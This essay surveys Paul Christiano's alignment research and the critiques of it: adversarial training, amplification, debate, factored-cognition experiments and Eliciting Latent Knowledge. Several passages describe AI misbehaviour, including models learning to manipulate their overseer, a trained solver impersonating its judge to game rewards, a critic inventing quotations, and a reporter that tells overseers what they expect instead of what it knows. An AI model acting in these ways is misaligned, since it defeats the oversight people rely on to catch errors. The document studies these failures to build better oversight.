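Ordinary training improves average performance, but some mistakes are unacceptable even once. Christiano's example in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He assumes that during training a judge can examine any record of what an agent saw and did, including an invented one, and decide whether it is catastrophic. The judge should call a record catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a plausible situation. Otherwise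 the judge would blame agents for bad luck, and no agent could be safe in every environment.

With unlimited computation, one could simply try the agent in every possible environment and train it on each catastrophe. That search is far too large, so Christiano replaces it with a game. Before the agent, A, does anything real, it plays against an adversary, B, which controls what A sees:

1. A and B take turns, which produces a record for the judge.
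2. If the record is catastrophic, A trains on it with a reward of −1 and B with a reward of +1. The games start again from zero.
3. If it isn't, B gets −1 and they play another game.
4. Once B has failed a set number of times in a row, A can act in the real world.

Adversarial training is one of three techniques Christiano considered in 2018. All three are meant to prevent what he called malign failures, in which a system stays competent but works toward the wrong goal. He didn't think it was possible or necessary to rule out every ordinary mistake.

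The adversary will always miss something. If the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. The world is also much more varied than any training procedure. Christiano therefore wanted to make the adversary's job easier, for example by letting it alter some of the model's internal computation. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, research done at OpenAI with his guidance, developed this approach. The approach could matter for a model that misbehaves only when it sees the answer to a calculation nobody can perform yet, because an adversary couldn't construct that input but might be able to describe it.

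In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), the nonprofit Redwood Research tried the basic technique on a small problem. A language model completed passages of text, and a second network had to reject any completion in which someone got hurt. People looked for injuries that the second network missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples. Afterwards, people needed about twice as long to find a new failure (26 minutes instead of 13 with a software tool, and 44 instead of 20 without it). The system was still far from never failing, since a person could defeat it within an hour.

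Verification, the second technique, means trying to prove that no input makes the model behave badly. Such proofs are very hard for large networks, and nobody can write down what "badly" means. Christiano suggested that a slow but trusted model of the overseer could serve as the definition. If researchers had such a model for the first round, they might use it to build a trusted model for the next.

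Transparency means looking inside the network. Christiano argues that only training makes a network intelligent, so any part capable of a clever betrayal must have been doing something during training. Researchers could look for that part while the model behaves normally. He imagines aliens who breed humans to solve math problems. From behavior alone, the aliens might conclude that humans always cooperate, but looking inside the humans' heads could reveal that they cooperate only out of fear. If a transparency tool revealed a potential catastrophe, Christiano would usually treat it as a near miss and rework the project. Repeatedly training away what the tool detects might remove only the failures that people can understand.

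These techniques need an overseer who can recognize catastrophes, and that overseer also makes mistakes. Christiano answers that the overseer can keep testing the same model. An overseer that fails in 10% of its searches wastes 10% of the tests, which is very different from a model failing on 10% of its inputs. This works only if the overseer doesn't keep missing the same flaw. Christiano considered worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning prosaic AGI might be impossible.

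### Three copies instead of one

Christiano proposes reliability amplification to keep failures from multiplying from round to round. The method, borrowed from engineering, is to consult several copies of the model so that the others can outvote a bad one.

If three independent copies are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are:

*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003*

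That is about 0.03%, or one error in roughly 3,300 decisions.

Unlike yes-or-no questions, real decisions may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random, the copies will rarely agree. In Christiano's version, the three copies talk, each proposes an action, and then they vote on which proposals are acceptable. The sound copies only have to be better than chance at spotting a bad proposal. In a longer task, the copies also need a shared plan so that the others can carry on if one fails. A malicious copy that is much smarter than the other two could still steer the vote.

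The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy gets one question in a thousand wrong, and it's the same question for all of them, voting can't push the error rate below 0.1%. On a question that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 65%. Developers could compare error rates before and after voting, but a mistake that all the copies make looks like a confident answer.

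Voting also takes time the copies could have used to work on the problem. Suppose each round of capability amplification makes errors ten times as common, and each round of voting makes them a hundred times rarer. One round of voting then cancels the increase in errors from two rounds of capability amplification, and the scheme makes progress only if those two rounds add more capability than the voting takes away. Christiano thought a balance of this kind was quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

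### Small pieces

Security amplification is meant to deal with the blind spots by making inputs that corrupt an agent harder to find. The difficulty should multiply with each round. A threat or a misleading argument can also make people judge badly, and a model that imitates them will inherit this weakness.

Christiano proposed meta-execution, in which no copy of the agent sees the whole input. Each copy gets a short message with pointers to other messages, and decides what the system should do next. In his example, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy might see a single word, while another sees only an assertion of the form "*x* has property *y*". Together they could work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to assemble the phrase, and the copies could make that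 harder by varying their methods at random. Christiano suggested testing this with human workers, who would try to make decisions without encountering an idea that an attacker wanted them to see.

In *Prize for probable problems* (March 2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his whole approach was doomed and listed the weak points he already knew of. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution. Simple parts that pass messages to one another can easily add up to a general-purpose computer. A hostile input could then contain a program that the system ends up running, although no worker sees anything suspicious. Hackers do something similar by chaining together harmless fragments of existing software. Limiting what each worker sees could make such an attack harder to notice. Christiano later added a note to his essay on security amplification saying that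 meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

Wei Dai won $5,000, the largest award, mainly for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*. Dai suspected that our understanding of how to help someone and leave them in control is like the knowledge a person uses to translate whole paragraphs, which no one could recover by asking about one word at a time. If a model learns this understanding from people who see large chunks of the world, some of those chunks may corrupt them, and the model will learn a corrupted version. But if the people see only small chunks, the model won't get all the information it needs.

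One answer in the discussion was that people can do useful work on tiny questions, such as naming a fact that relates humans, age and the ocean. That helps with factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that the same method can convey what it means to keep someone in control. Dai's objection is especially awkward because one safeguard, corrigibility, seems to require the broad understanding that another, security amplification, takes away.

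### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that "preserving alignment" made sense. A spam filter that can only sort messages is aligned, but we can't infer from that how it would behave with more power. Each new model in Christiano's loop takes on harder tasks and has more options, so it has to be aligned in situations where nobody has tested the earlier models.

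Armstrong also described how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the human asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one offers something he likes. Distillation then reinforces whatever wins his approval fastest. After a few more rounds, the models could be experts at persuading him, and he would depend on those same models to warn him about manipulation. Even honest assistants could push him toward almost any decision by how they summarize the facts. Armstrong suspected that if researchers solved all these problems, they might not need the loop.

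Dai replied that Armstrong had worked from an explainer that left out corrigibility. Each model is supposed to learn to be helpful and keep the user in control, which doesn't require a finished account of human values. Armstrong promised to look into it, but he had repeatedly tried and failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work. Dai also warned that learning corrigibility might be as hard as learning values. Dai's reply answers Armstrong's demand for a full theory of values, but an overseer who rewards the first appealing plan would still be training models to persuade.

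### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

Yudkowsky's favorite part of the scheme was imitation, because an exact copy of a decent person would have that person's motives. But he thought exact imitation required too much capability. It is harder to build a program that plays Go exactly like a particular master than one that beats him. By the same reasoning, an AI that could faithfully imitate a person for a day would already be dangerous, and the scheme needs such an AI to start. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his scheme didn't depend on it. His models could be much less capable than the people they learned from, as long as oversight and worst-case training kept them from pursuing anything harmful.

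Yudkowsky remembered an earlier proposal to train a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, and to test them against real people to eliminate the dishonest ones. Christiano said this had been one possible approach and there might be versions that needed less computation, but he had since become pessimistic about it. They agreed that a method that made AI a million times slower would be useless.

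A related objection was what Yudkowsky called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program works, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send out cellphone signals. A developer who only wants the puzzle solved can train on the easy check, while a careful one has to solve a new problem first. Christiano proposed using informed oversight to spot the hidden behavior and worst-case techniques to find situations where it might appear. He called both problems hard, but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

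Yudkowsky also thought that deference was unnatural for a capable mind. He compared it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime. Such a mind could exist, but the belief would conflict with everything else it knew, and it would have to keep avoiding the consequences as it got smarter. Similarly, a person might defer to aliens who eat babies, but would probably stop after enough reflection. Christiano had answered an earlier form of this worry in his 2017 essay. He expected corrigibility to be part of how the AI reasons, rather than a principle it would one day examine and reject. The two disagreed about how a future mind would work, and neither had a way to test his view.

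### Does training for a behavior produce it?

Yudkowsky's most general complaint was that Christiano often seemed to reason "We train for X and get X". Yudkowsky expected training to produce something that mostly does X, with strange quirks that appear on unusual inputs. Tiny changes to a picture, for example, could already make image classifiers badly wrong. He expected a powerful AI to keep generating unusual inputs for itself.

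Christiano replied that developers would train the model on those unusual inputs as they came up. He also needed the model only to avoid failures that people could never recover from, not to match human intentions in every detail. It could leave a wide safety margin around those failures. A reader pointed out that this is difficult if the AI's job is something like preventing nuclear war, because avoiding disaster is then part of every decision it makes.

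They also disagreed about whether more training would remove the quirks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would have a competitive training method that avoided them by the time people were building AGI. Christiano guessed that a large enough image classifier, trained on enough deliberately altered pictures, would probably learn to resist the alterations, and he asked whether Yudkowsky predicted the opposite.

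The injury filter in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* was a small test of the repair Christiano had in mind. I think the result somewhat supports Yudkowsky, because training on known failures made new ones harder to find but didn't eliminate them. However, the people looking for failures had only a software tool to help them, while Christiano's plan relies on an overseer much smarter than the model it checks.

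## Whether hard questions can be broken into parts, and what was tried next

Even if every model in the loop stays aligned, the scheme fails unless a group of limited agents can together do things that none of them could do alone. Yudkowsky challenged this assumption with a thought experiment in which the agents are copies of one smart person, and each copy lives for a single day. Each starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses calculus to account for how the slope of the error changes.

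Yudkowsky picked this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. The agents might still produce it by passing symbols around by rule, as a person could arrange Chinese characters from instructions without knowing Chinese. But they would then be running a program that none of them understands. Their good intentions wouldn't affect what it did, because nobody could tell whether it was using the method for good or ill.

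Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can form a system with bad aims, and that amplification works only if it adds capability without introducing such aims. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can decompose thinking. He suggested finding simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differed, and running the experiment.

### Experiments with people

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by splitting it into small parts, each handled by someone who sees only that part. Ought made this its main research program and contributed to an early test that Goldhaber and Evans (2020) describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. In late 2018, 103 programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each had ten minutes with a problem before handing the notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have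 needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

Some players used up their ten minutes reading what others had tried. One player recalled making the most progress when a predecessor had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the whole problem. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem without fixing a mistake in a single line of code.

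Goldhaber and Evans drew only a weak conclusion, since the players were inexperienced and nobody had rigorously compared them with people working alone. The relay also differed from amplification because it was a chain rather than a tree of separate questions. Rohin Shah had predicted before the games that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems, though he would have been much more optimistic about thirty minutes.

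Ought later switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of an expert's work. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they found any step weak, the procedure rejected the claim.

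The researchers collected 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, of which 24 were true. With settings chosen to keep false claims out, the procedure accepted 10 true claims and one false one, so it was right 69% of the time. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With other settings, the full procedure was right 59% of the time. Judges who saw a claim with no evidence reached 55% with similar tuning.

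The mistakes show what people miss when they see only part of a text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could establish this. Judges also found it hard to notice when evidence was missing.

OpenAI had more success in 2021 with a task that is easier to split. Jeffrey Wu, Christiano and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a book, then to summarize the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading all of it. The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020. Readers who had read the book gave about 5% of the summaries a score of six out of seven, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and gave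 about 15% a five. Many of the others read like lists of events. The researchers had also fixed the method of splitting in advance, so the model never had to work out how to split an unfamiliar problem.

### Wentworth's objection

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the experience of companies had already settled the question, because they constantly try to divide up cognitive work and mostly do it badly, even though most of their employees honestly want to help. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" in a post he described as an uncharitable rant.

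One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. An owner who knows contract law will usually get a better one than an owner who has to explain the business to a lawyer. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to close this gap, and they haven't. Wentworth accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well. But an alignment strategy based on decomposition has to split every subproblem, and one that resists splitting could ruin the result. An engineer who agreed with him recalled that everyone on a ten-person team needed to understand most of the project, because the best fix for a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm.

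Wei Dai, though skeptical of HCH himself, thought Wentworth was too confident. As Christiano and colleagues had argued in 2018, copies of one agent wouldn't have the conflicting interests that economists blame for most of the inefficiency of organizations. Wentworth replied that information is hard to pass on even when everyone wants the same thing. Another commenter described a group house during the pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating which risks to allow, until they let everyone take risks by paying one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of a covid infection. Although they already trusted one another to be honest, setting a price saved them a great deal of work.

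Wentworth also worried about which messages would travel up the tree. An agent far down might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. In an enormous tree, the messages that reach the top could be the ones people feel most compelled to pass on, whether or not they are true.

Shah replied that copies of a single model could all use one elaborate system for coordinating their work, which developers would have to create only once, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point and thought researchers should test such systems on people first. The relay players were strangers with no time to develop such a system, so their poor results don't show whether one would work.

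### One path through the tree

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, also breaks questions into parts, but a person has to check only one of them. One AI gives an answer and lists the claims that support it. A second AI, which wins by refuting the first, picks a claim to attack. They argue about that claim alone and keep narrowing the dispute until a person can judge it directly.

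Suppose every claim depends on ten others, down to six levels below the original answer. The whole tree contains 1,111,111 claims, but a debate visits only seven. The judge can accept the rest because the opponent could have attacked any of them and would have gained by exposing a false one.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large change to a program. The critic attacks one function, and the change's author defends it by tracing what it does. The critic then disputes one step, a call to a library of existing code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the installed version is different. A person can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program.

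In the first experiment, two AI players argued about a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time after six such pixels, compared with 59.4% after six random ones.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved how much an ideal debate could achieve when the judge can do only fairly quick computations. With one untrusted adviser, such a judge can settle questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. Nobody could examine every line of play, but the debaters can play the game, and the judge only has to see who won.

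The theorem shows that honest debaters have a winning strategy, but Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may not find it. They also show that a fallible judge can do disproportionate harm. In some cases, debaters who would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, each wrong label eventually adds little more than one mistake.

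### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes reported the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in OpenAI's debate experiments with people. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong, but has only a 1% chance of attacking the right step. The judge can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere", because anyone could say that about a long argument that is correct.

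Christiano concluded that amplification has a similar limit. He still thought the tree of questions could be far larger than the overseer could handle alone, but its size now seemed to depend on how capable the models were.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem with a form of debate in which Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice's argument hides an error that neither can find, Bob can assign low probabilities, and Alice can't show that any of them is unreasonable. Bob therefore wins on average, and he needs only somewhat more computation than Alice.

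However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. In the 100-step example, each step taken alone is 99% likely to be true, yet the conclusion is certainly false. A sound argument of the same form would differ by only one percentage point per step, too little for anyone to notice. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. If she has none, the method rejects her claim even when it is true. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, but a revision corrected this. The work offers a mathematical guarantee and includes no experiments on trained models.

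### Judging the finished result

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling, a plan for training AI with reward models. They illustrated it with an AI that writes a fantasy novel. Someone has to judge the novel to reward the AI, so developers first train simpler models to summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters. Each of these models learns from its own reward model, with help from still simpler models if necessary.

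Here the helpers only help a person evaluate what the main model has done, whereas in amplification they work on parts of the task itself. Christiano saw this as an advantage because the main model can act on an intuition that nobody else understands, as long as the results look good afterwards. But a group of weaker models then has to keep a stronger one under control, and a dangerous plan may look harmless until it has succeeded.

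### Debate in practice

Recent experiments mostly use a shallow form of debate, in which one model answers, another criticizes and a weaker one judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether the critic helps the judge recognize correct answers, since developers could use the judge's verdicts as rewards. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. For comparison, the judge also evaluated answers that the answering model defended without a critic.

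In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The other two pairings showed no significant difference. Adding rebuttals had no measurable effect. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule.

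Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained the debaters. They trained a Google model to solve competition-style math problems, using rewards from a weaker judge model that didn't have the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant.

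In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, which matters more in practice because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

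The critic wasn't reliably honest. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for objecting, so it learned to object. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate, so the researchers capped them at 150 words. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy.

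Both experiments are good evidence for adding a critic, but they provide little evidence about decomposition, because the debaters exchange a speech or two about a whole answer and never narrow the debate to smaller questions.

Debate has done less well with human judges. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. People who saw AI arguments for both sides were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw search results and relevant quotations, but no AI conclusions, were right 73.3% of the time. The model had not been trained to argue for both sides, and its arguments were long.

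The same work lists iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling among methods "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". OpenAI's book summaries come closest to an exception.

### What the model knows and the overseer doesn't

In the summer of 2019, Wentworth asked Christiano what he would do when Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would return to more foundational research, and he did. But the limit that most concerned him would have remained even if the experiments had succeeded. A model may predict from past data how a plan will turn out when the overseer can't see why, a problem he had already met in designing rewards. If no series of small questions leads to the same conclusion, a team of helpers can't help the overseer understand it.

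Imitative generalization, which Barnes explained in a 2021 essay, was Christiano's next attempt. Suppose people have labelled photographs of dogs, and every husky happens to be standing on snow. An ordinary network may learn that snow means husky. In imitative generalization, the computer instead searches for a set of notes, *z*, that would help a person label the photographs. It looks for the notes that maximize

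*log (how plausible people find z) + the sum, over all labelled examples, of log (the probability that a person using z gives the correct label)*

Notes about fur and ears fit the photographs as well as a note about snow does, and people find them more plausible. A person, or a model imitating one, can then use the notes on new photographs. For harder subjects, the notes might be too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification or debate to use them. Christiano saw the method as a continuation of iterated amplification, and thought HCH limited both in much the same way.

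He then turned to the cases that this method can't handle. In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center, which he had founded that year, published a report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). This is the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect the information it contains when the overseer can't check them. He wrote the report with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, building on his earlier work on informed oversight.

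The main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted video looks good. But a thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal state may contain information about the theft, since the AI had to model the theft to predict the video. Developers therefore train a second system, the reporter, to read that internal state and report whether the diamond is still there.

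People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would fit all of them:

- A direct translator finds what the AI believes about the diamond and puts it into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and says that.

When the thief uses a photograph, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training can't distinguish the two because they give the same answers wherever people know the truth. Preferring the simpler reporter might not help, since the AI's concepts may be very hard to translate into ours, which would make the direct translator complex. Amplification could let people label harder cases, but the ELK report considers the possibility that no team could come to understand new ways of predicting the world as fast as training discovers them.

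Christiano and his coauthors wanted a method that would work even in that worst case. They would propose one, look for a situation in which it failed, and start again. In early 2022, the Center invited outside proposals, received 197, and awarded $274,000 to the more promising ones, but none solved the problem. Christiano acknowledged that the worst case might not arise until long after AI had transformed the world. He chose a research method that didn't rely on that, but he expected most researchers to care more about whether a technique works in practice.

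The Center has since focused on mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. If researchers could explain why the AI normally predicts a picture of the diamond, they might notice when it makes the same prediction for a different reason, such as a photograph in front of the camera. Christiano left in 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In late 2025, the Center described the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. Such an estimate might reveal a failure that happens once in a billion runs, which random inputs would almost never reveal.
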